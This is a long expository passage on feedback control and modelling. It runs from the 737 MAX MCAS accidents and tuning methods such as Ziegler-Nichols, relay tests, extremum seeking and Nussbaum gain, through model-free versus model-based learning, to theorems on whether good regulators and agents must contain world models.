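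The faulty sensor, like the candle, added a fixed amount to the reading. A room that is 5 degrees too cold is only uncomfortable. But for the faulty reading to fall below the MCAS limit, the real angle of attack would have had to be 21 degrees below that limit, which is far too low for level flight.

Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any mistake MCAS made. Its safety analysis assumed that they would respond within three seconds and use the trim switches to cancel each unwanted movement completely. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but, on this assumption, judged them no worse than a single one. Simulator tests didn't include a false reading from a vane, and they covered a tail movement of only 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at low speed.

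A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Neither crew had read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. The aircraft should have displayed a warning that its two vanes disagreed, but a software mistake made this warning work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't chosen. The first crew's report to the mechanics therefore didn't mention the disagreement, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

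On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 people on board. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), names the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. France's BEA (2023) agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew had acted before MCAS switched on. The American NTSB disputed the Ethiopian account of the sensor, saying that the vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. A sensor without its vane no longer follows the airflow, so lowering the nose doesn't correct its reading.

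The NTSB also noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline flying the MAX four months before the second crash. Telling operators about the software evidently did not make it safe while it still depended on one vane. The Indonesian investigators had already listed this dependence among nine contributing factors in the first accident, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

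More sensors help if the controller compares them. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. Adding a third allows the two that agree to outvote the other. Stein explains that a system needs 2f + 1 channels for the working ones to outvote f failures. Voting doesn't protect against a design mistake that all the channels share, so the Airbus A320's flight control computers use two makes of processor and programs that different teams wrote in different languages.

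Two vanes would have been enough for MCAS, because the 737 MAX can fly without it. If the readings disagreed, the software could have switched itself off and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. A pilot couldn't have kept the X-29 in the air for long without a working controller, so its designers gave it three digital control channels and three analogue ones as a backup.

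## How can a controller be tuned without a model?

Earlier sections used a gain of 5 for the heated room's controller without explaining how to choose it. A designer can calculate a suitable gain from an accurate equation for the room or, without one, act on the room, watch what happens and keep the settings that work. Some methods also let the controller determine automatically whether more heat warms the room or cools it.

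### The homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes the homeostat, a machine he built to search for its own settings. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends a current that turns the magnets in the other three. Depending on the direction and strength of these connections, the magnets either settle after one is pushed or swing further and further out.

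Each unit also has a switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the unit's incoming current a different direction and strength. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. If a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay starts moving that unit's switch, one position every two or three seconds, until the magnet comes back. The four switches have 390,625 possible combinations. The machine cannot calculate which of them are stable, so it abandons any combination that lets a magnet stray too far and keeps the first one that doesn't. Ashby later called this "hunt and stick", which he preferred to "trial and error" because the important part is the success at the end.

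In one test, he connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet outwards instead of back. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

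Ashby compares this with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would respond to a slight roll by rolling the aircraft further, and would keep doing so. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll reached the limit at which its switches start to move.

The method therefore works only if that limit is well short of disaster. The delay between trials must also be long enough for a good setting to show its effect, but short enough to limit the damage from a bad one. Ashby adds that the homeostat can't avoid sudden traps, such as a powerful spring that would be released if the magnets reached one particular position.

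The greatest difficulty is time. Ashby supposes that each combination of settings has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the machine takes an average of one second to find one that is. If a single combination has to suit N environments, and the chances are independent, the average search takes

10^(N − 1) seconds

Three environments take 100 seconds, but twenty take about 3.2 billion centuries. Ashby points out that several environments can also be treated as one large environment, so the same problem arises when a machine has many connected parts. He thought a homeostat with a hundred fully connected units instead of four would have practically no chance of success. He also tested random sets of linear equations and concluded that large systems assembled at random are probably unstable, although he warned that his results proved little.

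The search is much faster if each part can keep a successful setting while the others continue to change. By Ashby's figures, twenty parts that search one after another would need about 20 seconds in total. This works only if changing one part doesn't disturb those that have already settled. Ashby argued that brains must adapt piecemeal in this way, because an infant doesn't acquire all its adult abilities at once through one lucky combination.

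### Finding the edge of instability

The homeostat detects only whether a setting has failed, but an engineer can learn much more from how a system behaves when it is close to failing. In 1942, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a way to tune industrial controllers using two measurements. The engineer turns off integral and derivative action, then raises the proportional gain until the controlled quantity oscillates with constant amplitude. The gain at that point is the critical gain, and the time each oscillation takes is the critical period. Simple formulas convert these two numbers into controller settings.

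In the heated room with the wireless thermometer, readings arrive two minutes late. As the engineer raises the gain, c, disturbances take longer to die away. At the critical gain, 7.85 units per degree, the temperature swings steadily with a period of 8 minutes. The rule for a proportional controller is to use half that gain, or about 3.9. On a 5-degree day, the room then settles about 0.25 degrees below its set point.

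The engineer has not measured the room's heat loss, the heater's effect or the delay. Yet the setting has a gain margin of exactly 2 and, in this room, a phase margin of 45 degrees. Military aircraft typically need the same margins.

Ziegler and Nichols's rule for PI control uses 45% of the critical gain and sets the strength of the integral action from the critical period. For this room, c is about 3.5 and the integral setting, g, is about 0.53. The steady error disappears, but the phase margin falls to 25 degrees, so the temperature swings several times after a disturbance before it settles. An engineer would have to reduce both settings to reduce the swings.

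The test requires a system that can swing safely and has a critical gain. The room without a delay has no critical gain. The results also apply only to the system as it was when tested. If an electrician later doubles the heater's power, a gain of 3.9 puts the tested room back at the edge of instability.

### The relay test

Holding a factory process at the edge of instability is slow and risky. In 1984, Karl Johan Åström and Tore Hägglund proposed a test that automatically produces a limited oscillation. They replaced the controller with a relay, which switches between two outputs depending on whether the error is positive or negative.

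In the heated room, the relay could switch the heater between off and 3 kilowatts. On a 5-degree day, the room cools by 0.1 degrees per minute with the heater off and warms at the same rate with it on full. When the room warms past 20 degrees, the relay doesn't receive that reading for another two minutes, so the room reaches 20.2 degrees before the heater goes off. Because of the same delay, it then cools to 19.8 degrees before the heater comes on again. The temperature therefore oscillates between 0.2 degrees above and below the set point, with a period of 8 minutes.

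The formula for the critical gain is

critical gain ≈ 4h/(πa)

where h is how far the relay moves the output to either side of its average and a is how far the temperature moves to either side of its own average. Here h is 1 unit and a is 0.2 degrees, so the estimate is about 6.4. The period is correct, but the true critical gain is 7.85, so the estimate is 19% too low.

The error comes from treating the swings as sine waves. The relay's output is a square wave, which consists of a sine wave of height 4h/π and a series of smaller, faster ones. If the controlled system filters out the faster waves, its swing is close to a sine wave and the formula is accurate. The heated room doesn't filter them out well enough. Its temperature rises and falls in straight lines, making a triangular wave whose main sine wave is 81% as high as its peak. Using that height, 0.162 degrees, instead of 0.2 gives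 exactly 7.85.

In this room the mistake is a safe one, because it lowers the gain. Half of 6.4 is 3.2, which leaves a steady error of 0.31 degrees instead of 0.25. The relay test also lets the engineer limit the swing in advance by choosing a smaller h, although the two outputs must still lie on either side of the one that holds the temperature steady. *Simulation work on Fractional Order PIλ Control Strategy for speed control* (2014) shows the whole procedure for a simulated electric motor. A relay with an h of 0.5 made the motor's speed swing by 0.2 with a period of 2.4, so the estimated critical gain was 3.18. Ziegler and Nichols's rule then gave a proportional gain of 1.43 and an integral setting of 0.72.

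### Extremum seeking

These tests assume that somebody has chosen a set point. Sometimes, though, the aim is to make a quantity as large or small as possible, and nobody knows what that limit is. For example, the fan speed at which a heat pump delivers the most heat per unit of electricity might change with the weather.

Extremum seeking tunes a setting by varying it slightly and observing whether the result improves. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces the method to the French engineer Maurice Leblanc, who proposed it for electric railways in 1922.

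Let x be the fan speed and y the heat delivered per unit of electricity. The controller adds a small, regular variation to its current estimate of the best speed, x̂:

x = x̂ + a·sin(ωt)

If y increases with x at this point, y rises and falls in step with the variation. If y decreases with x, it falls when x rises. To tell these cases apart, the controller multiplies y by sin(ωt) and averages the result over time. For a small variation, the average is

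a × (slope of y) / 2

The controller then changes x̂ at a rate proportional to this average, so x̂ moves towards the peak and stops where the slope is zero.

Suppose that y = 4 − (x − 3)², so the best speed is 3, and that a is 0.1. At a speed of 2, the slope is 2 and the average is 0.1, so the controller raises the speed. At a speed of 4, the average is −0.1, so the controller lowers the speed. The controller needs only the measured values of y, not the formula.

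Miroslav Krstic and Hsin-Hsiung Wang proved in 2000 that the method converges to the neighbourhood of a peak under certain conditions. The variation has to be slow enough for the system to keep up, and the estimate has to move more slowly still. The controller never settles exactly at the peak, because it has to keep varying x to detect a change in the slope. It also responds only to the local slope, so it can stay near a small peak and miss a higher one elsewhere.

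A delay in y can make the controller move away from the peak. If y arrives two minutes late and the variation has a period of 4 minutes, the reading is half a cycle behind and the average has the wrong sign. With a period of 8 minutes, the average is zero. With a period of 80 minutes, the delay hardly matters, but each measurement of the slope takes more than an hour.

A 1958 paper predicted that extremum seeking would be too slow for systems with many adjustable parameters and several delays, and that engineers would need increasingly accurate models. Oliveira considers this prediction mistaken, since industry still uses the method and researchers have extended it to systems with long delays. But his own solution for delays supports part of the prediction, because it uses a predictor, which he says is always model-based. The predictor needs an estimate of how sharply the peak curves, which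 the controller obtains from its own measurements instead of from the designer.

### When the direction is unknown

When the previous section's heat pump was left in cooling mode, its controller could not detect that it was pushing the temperature the wrong way. In the early 1980s, the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could stabilise every system in a simple class of linear systems unless it was designed with the direction of its effect already known. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts how the mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved this conjecture in 1983.

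Nussbaum's controller keeps a running total, z, of the squared error, and uses it to set both the size and the direction of the gain. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) gives a version of the rule that, in the notation of the heated room, is

o = N(z)·e, with N(z) = z²·cos(z) and dz/dt = e²

As z grows, N alternates between positive and negative, and its swings get larger. The controller therefore heats, then cools, then heats more strongly, and so on.

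A short calculation shows why this works. Leave out the heat loss, so that the error obeys de/dt = −k·o, where k may be positive or negative. Then e² changes at the rate −2k·N(z)·e², and since e² is the rate at which z grows,

e² = e₀² − 2k × (area under N from 0 to z)

where e₀ is the initial error. If z grew for ever, the area under N would swing between larger and larger positive and negative values. Whatever the sign of k, the right-hand side would eventually become negative, which is impossible for a square. So z must stop growing, and it can do so only if the error goes to zero.

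Suppose the room starts 1 degree too cold, with k at −0.1. If the heat pump is in cooling mode, the error rises to about 1.05 degrees before N changes sign, then falls to zero. If the heat pump is in heating mode, the controller starts in the right direction, but with so little gain that the error has fallen only to 0.95 degrees when N changes sign. The controller then pushes the wrong way until the room is 2.2 degrees too cold, when N changes sign again and the error falls to zero. Starting in the right direction gives the worse result because the controller changes direction according to the accumulated error and doesn't check whether its last action helped.

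A steady heat loss is a more serious problem because it keeps the error from staying at zero, so z keeps growing and N eventually changes direction again, even if the temperature was being controlled well. Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith also showed that Nussbaum's controller can fail if the system contains fast effects that the equations leave out. Systems with several unknown directions, or with a direction whose strength varies over time, are also difficult. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a counterexample in which existing versions of the method don't work, and uses extremum seeking instead. Nussbaum's result shows that a controller can in principle learn the direction during operation, but an engineer who can test the direction first has good reason to do so.

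### "Model-free control"

Michel Fliess and Cédric Join developed a method that they call model-free control, although it uses an equation for the controlled system. In *Model-free control* (2013), they replace the unknown full description of the system with an "ultra-local model". For the heated room, this is

dp/dt = F + α·o

where p is the temperature, o is the controller's output and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. F stands for everything else, including the heat loss and any mistake in α. The equation holds only briefly, so the controller has to keep re-estimating F. *Model-Free Control Design Procedure Applied to Lateral Vehicle Control* (2023) gives the simplest way to do this, which is to take the latest measured rate of change and subtract α times the previous output.

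The controller then chooses its next output as

o = (λ·e − F̂)/α

where F̂ is the estimate of F and λ is how fast the error should shrink. If F̂ is accurate, the error falls at the rate λ·e.

Suppose half the heater's elements have burnt out on a 5-degree day, so k is 0.05, but α is still 0.1. With the room steady at 20 degrees, the controller calls for 2 units and F̂ is −0.2. Half of this is real heat loss, and the other half is heat that the broken elements fail to deliver. The controller can't separate the two, but it needs only their sum to keep the room at 20 degrees.

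The engineer doesn't need an exact value for α. With this simple estimate, α must have the same sign as k and be more than half as large, or each correction leaves an error at least as large as the one before. So the engineer still needs to know the direction of the heater's effect and, very roughly, its size.

An equation relating output to temperature is a model under the definition used here, however often the controller revises it, because anyone who knew F̂ and α could predict how the temperature would change over the next minute. But Fliess and Join's method doesn't require the designer to prepare a description of the whole system in advance.

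The same controller can also be written without the equation. Substituting the estimate of F into the rule for the output gives

new output = previous output + (λ·e − dp/dt)/α

With a constant set point, −dp/dt is the rate at which the error changes. Adding up all the changes in output therefore gives one term proportional to the error and another proportional to the accumulated error, which is PI control. If the controller updates every Δ minutes, its proportional gain is 1/(αΔ) and its integral setting is λ/(αΔ). A device that stores F̂ and one that stores a running total of the error could thus produce identical outputs.

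*Defense against DoS and load altering attacks via model-free control* (2021) says that the method is much easier to tune than an ordinary PID controller, because any positive λ works if the estimate of F is good. The estimate is not good in the room with the two-minute delay, because it combines an old temperature with a recent output. Updating every minute with α at 0.1 amounts to a proportional gain of 10, above the critical gain of 7.85. The engineer still has to find a safe gain, but does it by choosing α and the time between updates.

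### The price of having no model

A controller for a robot or a chemical plant may have dozens of settings, and each trial takes time and wears the equipment. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a controller by trying actions and scoring the results. Model-based versions use the trials to estimate equations for the system, then calculate a controller from those equations. Model-free versions adjust the controller directly from the scores.

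Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compare how many trials the two approaches need on a standard problem. The system is linear with random noise, and the controller has to keep the squares of the system's variables small. Here n is the number of variables that describe the system, m is the number of inputs the controller can adjust, H is the number of steps in each trial, and N is the number of trials.

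The model-based method applies random inputs, fits the system's equations to the results and calculates the best controller for the fitted equations. The model-free method, called policy gradient, adds random variations to the controller's actions and shifts its gains towards the variations that scored well. Luck also affects the scores, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score they would have expected anyway. The table shows how far each method's final cost is above the best possible cost, ignoring constant factors.

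| Method | Excess cost after many trials |
|---|---|
| Fit a model, then calculate | nm/N |
| Policy gradient with almost no baseline | H²mn³/N |
| Policy gradient with the exact expected cost from each state | Hmn²/N |
| Policy gradient with the exact advantage of each action | m²n/N |

With 10 variables, 5 inputs and 50 steps, the policy gradient method needs about 250,000 times as many trials as the model-based method with almost no baseline, 500 times as many with the expected cost as the baseline, and 5 times as many with the advantage. The last two figures understate the model-free method's disadvantage, because Tu and Recht supplied the exact baselines, which normally require a model to calculate. They also prove that, for the systems they studied, no method can improve on nm/N by more than a constant factor.

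Those systems are unusually simple because the controller can cancel the whole state at every step and the objective does not penalize its actions. Tu and Recht chose them partly because policy gradient is guaranteed to find the best controller for them, which is not true in general. The results also apply only after many trials. For a system with one variable and one input, like the heated room, there is only one gain to find and the factors of n and m disappear, so a model helps much less.

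Experiments on more complicated systems had similar results. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) compared two ways of training the same learning algorithm for a real soft robot, either directly on the robot's movements or with the help of simulated movements from a learned model. Direct training performed worse, which the paper attributes to the large amount of real experience that model-free methods need. The comparison used only three random starting points. In *Sample-Efficient Online Control Policy Learning with Real-Time Recursive Model Updates* (2025), the model-free methods needed more data than the model-based ones to control a simulated two-jointed arm, even though one of the model-free methods was designed to use little data.

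Having a model doesn't by itself make learning fast. *Precision at Speed* (2026) compares several model-based methods for controlling a hydraulic excavator. The new method needed 20 practice runs to reach a level of performance that had taken an earlier one more than 100. All the methods learned a model, so the difference came from the kind of model and how they used it.

A wrong model can also limit the final result. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) notes that models can greatly reduce the number of physical trials, but their errors can bias the controller. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods learn more slowly but often do better in the end. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) reports an example from simulated fluid flow, where model-free training achieved a 17.6% reduction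 and two versions of a model-based method achieved 16.0% and 17.1%. Each model-free run used 120,320 interactions, which are far easier to collect in a simulator than on a machine that wears out.

The two approaches are not always clearly distinct. Many model-free methods store past experience in a "replay buffer", a list of what the state was, what the controller did and what happened next, and train on it repeatedly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that this list can count as a model of the system, though it contains no equations. It resembles the dated list of inputs and outputs from which Ashby's observer learned to predict a black box.

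## Must every good regulator be a model of what it regulates?

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, yet a thermostat contains no model of the room it heats. Conant and Ashby concluded that an engineer planning to control the traffic around an airport could begin by building a model, without the "nagging fear" that the work would prove useless. They also concluded that brain scientists could stop asking whether the brain models its environment, because a successful brain must do so.

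The theorem in the paper is correct but much weaker than the title's claim. Later theorems come closer to that claim, but only for regulators that meet conditions a thermostat doesn't.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends on R and S through a fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S). In the heated room, S could be the outdoor temperature, R the heater setting, and Z the temperature the room settles at.

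The state varies at random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator may also choose at random, so its behaviour is a set of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), the chance of each response R in each state S. A regulator is optimal if it minimises H(Z), the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators, those with no unnecessary randomness, always respond to the same state in the same way, so R is a function of S.

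In a plain explanation of the proof, Alfred Harwood illustrates it with a system with three equally likely states. In state s₁, the response r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂, both r₂ and r₃ lead to z₁. In s₃, at least one response leads to z₁. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin to choose between r₁ and r₂ in s₁, and gets z₁ in the other two states. The outcome is then z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always responds to s₁ with r₁, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is zero.

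The proof starts from the fact that making two probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities p_a and p_b, with p_a at least as large as p_b, and an amount δ moves from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. The entropy then changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log[(p_b − δ)/(p_a + δ)]

The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 give 0.81 bits.

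Suppose an optimal regulator responds to the same state in ways that sometimes lead to z_a and sometimes to z_b. One of these outcomes, say z_a, must be at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to z_a in that state, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. But no regulator can achieve a lower entropy than an optimal one, so an optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state.

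An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, such as r₂ and r₃ in state s₂. Replacing the random choice with a fixed one changes none of the outcomes, so the regulator remains optimal. Once it makes a fixed choice in every state, R is a function of S, which completes the proof.

### Is a function a model?

The step from "function" to "model" depends on what counts as a model. Conant and Ashby considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that shows only the connections correctly, but found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. In the end, they counted a regulator as a model if its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping".

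However, a mapping can discard everything about the system. Suppose the level of a garden water barrel depends on how much rain falls and how much water people take. If somebody leaves a hose running into the barrel all day, it is full every evening, so the entropy of its evening level is zero. "Hose on" is a function of the rain and the water use, because every combination gets exactly one response. But the response is always the same, so nobody could learn anything about the garden from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection and cites a 2021 discussion by the researcher John Wentworth.

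Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as the earlier example of a room stuck at 12 degrees showed. With the three heater settings and four kinds of weather in the earlier table, the best controller misses 20 degrees only on the coldest day. Another controller could hold the room at 15 degrees on the three colder days and heat it to 30 on the mildest. Both have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so they are equally optimal by the theorem's standard. Conant and Ashby first defined a regulator as successful if the outcome belongs to a set of good outcomes, which would rule this out. They switched to entropy for the theorem, partly because it applies even to outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a net.

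The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system. It therefore leaves out the task of working out the state from imperfect instruments, which is often the hard part of regulation. Wentworth points out that a device would qualify as a model if it simply copied the state it receives.

Even a function that distinguishes between states can contain very little information about the system. The best controller in the table sets the heater to 1, 1.5, 2 and 2 kilowatts as the weather gets colder. These settings alone don't show that the room misses its target on the coldest day. Working that out requires ψ, the rule that connects the setting and the weather to the room's temperature. The proof doesn't require the regulator to contain ψ.

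Several readers found these gaps. The mathematician John Baez said in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it did not clearly state its assumptions and conclusion, so he worked out his own version of what the theorem should be. Wentworth thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Harwood considers the theorem a neat result about random variables and entropy, but not really about models.

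Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, although these would be "unnecessarily complex". They also required the probabilities of the system's states to stay constant, or to change slowly enough for the regulator's mapping to change with them. They thought the modelling was weaker in regulators that act on errors than in those that act on causes. Their closing claim that the brain must model its environment goes well beyond what they proved, which is that the simplest optimal regulators respond consistently.

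### A memory that has to serve many tasks

Wentworth suggested two repairs. The smaller one gives the regulator some data, X, instead of direct access to the state. Suppose a heating controller receives a weather report in either English or French. The best heater setting depends on the temperature in the report but not on the language. A simplest optimal controller therefore chooses the same setting for both versions, as if it had worked out the temperature and used only that.

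If the data leave the state uncertain, the same argument works with probabilities, but with a different measure of success: the regulator maximises the expected value of the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator then responds only to the probabilities of the possible states given the data. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds when success means low entropy.

This first repair doesn't prove that the regulator contains a model. A controller could produce the same behaviour by looking up each weather report in a long list that gives a heater setting for each one, without ever estimating the temperature. Wentworth therefore bases his larger repair on what information the regulator has to store.

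Suppose a gardener reads the weather forecast in the morning, writes a note and throws the newspaper away. In the evening, the gardener learns which plant is outside and has only the note to help decide whether to cover it. Covering a plant is worthwhile if the chance of frost exceeds the cost of covering it divided by the plant's value. This threshold is 50% for a plant worth twice the cost of covering it and 10% for one worth ten times the cost.

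If the same plant is outside every night, the gardener only needs to write "cover" or "don't cover". If it could be any of nine plants, with thresholds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the gardener has to write down which of ten ranges the chance of frost falls in. If there were a plant for every possible threshold, the gardener would have to write down the exact chance of frost.

In Wentworth's general version, the forecast is the data X, the note is a memory M, and the plant is later information Y, which determines the task. The tasks must be varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one task requires different responses to them. The regulator must also perform every task as well as possible while storing as little as possible.

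Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given X. If two forecasts imply the same probabilities, the best decision is the same for every plant, so the shortest sufficient note is the same for both. If they imply different probabilities, the best decision differs for at least one plant, and because the gardener can't consult the newspaper again, the notes must differ too.

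This result is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", because somebody who understood the note could use it to predict the weather. But the argument depends on the gardener learning which plant will be outside only after the newspaper is gone. A gardener who knew in the morning could write down just the decision, and one who kept the newspaper would need no note.

Wentworth's theorem requires the memory to represent the state of the system, but not how the system responds to each action. For example, a note giving a 30% chance of frost doesn't include what frost does to a lemon tree. The gardener uses that knowledge when turning the note into a decision.

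The set-up resembles machine learning, in which a neural network learns from training data, stores what it learned in its numerical settings, and later receives new questions. Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most kinds of network but warned that each case would need careful work. His proof also assumes that the regulator is perfectly successful and as economical as possible, neither of which is true of real networks.

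### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about knowledge of how the system responds to actions, which Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover. Their theorem applies to agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve goals.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads to a given next state depends only on the current state and never changes. An agent can get from any state to any other, though it may take many attempts. The agent observes the state exactly, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

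A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem assumes this bound for every goal of depth up to n, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

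Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, from the agent's choices alone, without observing the environment. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose an old boiler lights on 70% of attempts, and an agent familiar with it has to choose between two buttons. The agent succeeds with button A if at most r of the next ten attempts light the boiler, and with button B if more than r do.

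When r is 6, button A gives a 35% chance of success and button B gives 65%, so B is better. When r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so A is better. A questioner who had never seen the boiler could raise r one step at a time, see the agent switch buttons at 7, and estimate that the boiler lights on 7 out of 10 attempts. More attempts would give a finer estimate. An agent that sometimes chooses badly might switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

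For this boiler, the formula limits the error to about 0.065 if the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 101. The same limit applies to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals up to depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails needs accurate information to achieve this success rate on long goals.

Rare events are an exception. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a flood, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times that probability. Such an agent could therefore treat the flood as impossible without contradicting the theorem.

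A second theorem exempts short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It can know that the old boiler lights more reliably than the new one without knowing how reliable either is. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about any individual transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect.

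They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on agents being competent at every goal, although the environment was tiny.

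### What "contains" means here

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. But "model-free" describes how a program learns, and a program that learns without an explicit model may still end up with all the information a model would contain.

Their theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent makes predictions or has a separate part that represents the environment. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Someone could extract the transition probabilities from that table, so it contains a model in the sense that it contains the information. Whether this is enough depends on the definition of "world model", which remains unsettled. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and accepts that even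 a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model.

The theorem is also less surprising given the goals it uses. A question about whether more than seven out of ten attempts will succeed is nearly a bet on the probability of success, so an agent that chooses well on many such questions must have information about that probability. The theorem doesn't show that an agent needs the same knowledge for ordinary goals, such as keeping several rooms comfortable.

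*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses much simpler goals. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The boiler has a 34% chance of lighting three times in a row and a 30% chance of failing once, so the best choice is the three successes. It has only a 24% chance of lighting four times in a row, so the single failure is a better choice than four successes. These two choices are enough to show that the boiler lights on between 68% and 72% of attempts.

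Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than one half. Without this limit, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing, and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent.

The last extension covers agents that can't observe the state exactly. Oddly, its result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the real states and have no time limit. After the first choice, the agent can achieve the best possible results by acting at random until the right situations have occurred often enough. The agent needs skill only to calculate that first choice, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell.

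Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, an agent can be optimal without information about the hidden states behind them. This matters for feedback control, because a thermostat's goal is a temperature reading. Cifuentes adds that penalising the agent for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

### Regulation as compression

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) looks for evidence of a model in a single record of successful regulation, without assuming probabilities for the system's states. He treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as computer programs that exchange signals and produce a record of readings. The complexity of a record, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A record that repeats "20 degrees" a thousand times has low complexity, while one that varies unpredictably has high complexity.

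A regulator is good, on this account, if it makes the record simpler. Ruffini measures the improvement as

Δ = K(record with the regulator off) − K(record with the regulator on)

He defines the information that the regulator shares with the world as

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest description of both together. If M is greater than zero, knowing the regulator makes it possible to describe the world more briefly, and Ruffini counts this as containing a model.

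His main result concerns an observer who sees the regulated record, x, and considers which pair of programs might have produced it. The observer starts by treating shorter programs as more likely, with each extra bit halving the probability. The result is

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. The proof uses the fact that the world produces the unregulated record on its own, so the world must be at least about as complex as that record. A complex world makes for a long description and therefore a low probability, unless the regulator's description overlaps with the world's. Ruffini concludes that as Δ grows, it becomes exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

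That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the water barrel's level over a thousand evenings without the hose takes 5,000 bits to describe, because rain and water use are irregular. With the hose running, the barrel is full every evening, so the record takes a few bits to describe and Δ is nearly 5,000. But "leave the hose on" is a very short program, and a regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M is close to zero even though the regulation is perfect.

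The formula does give this pair a tiny probability, but only because an observer who sees only full barrels has simpler explanations, such as a rainy garden where nobody takes water. An observer who also saw the unregulated record could rule those out. Ruffini gives a sharper version of the formula with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which he drops for simplicity. Since M can't exceed K(R) by more than a small amount, this factor cancels any advantage a regulator gains merely by containing more information about the world. Among regulators of equal complexity in the same world, the record still favours the one that shares more information with the world.

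No program can calculate K for every record, so researchers estimate it with file-compression software. Ruffini also stresses that a regulator may behave as if it were minimising complexity without calculating it.

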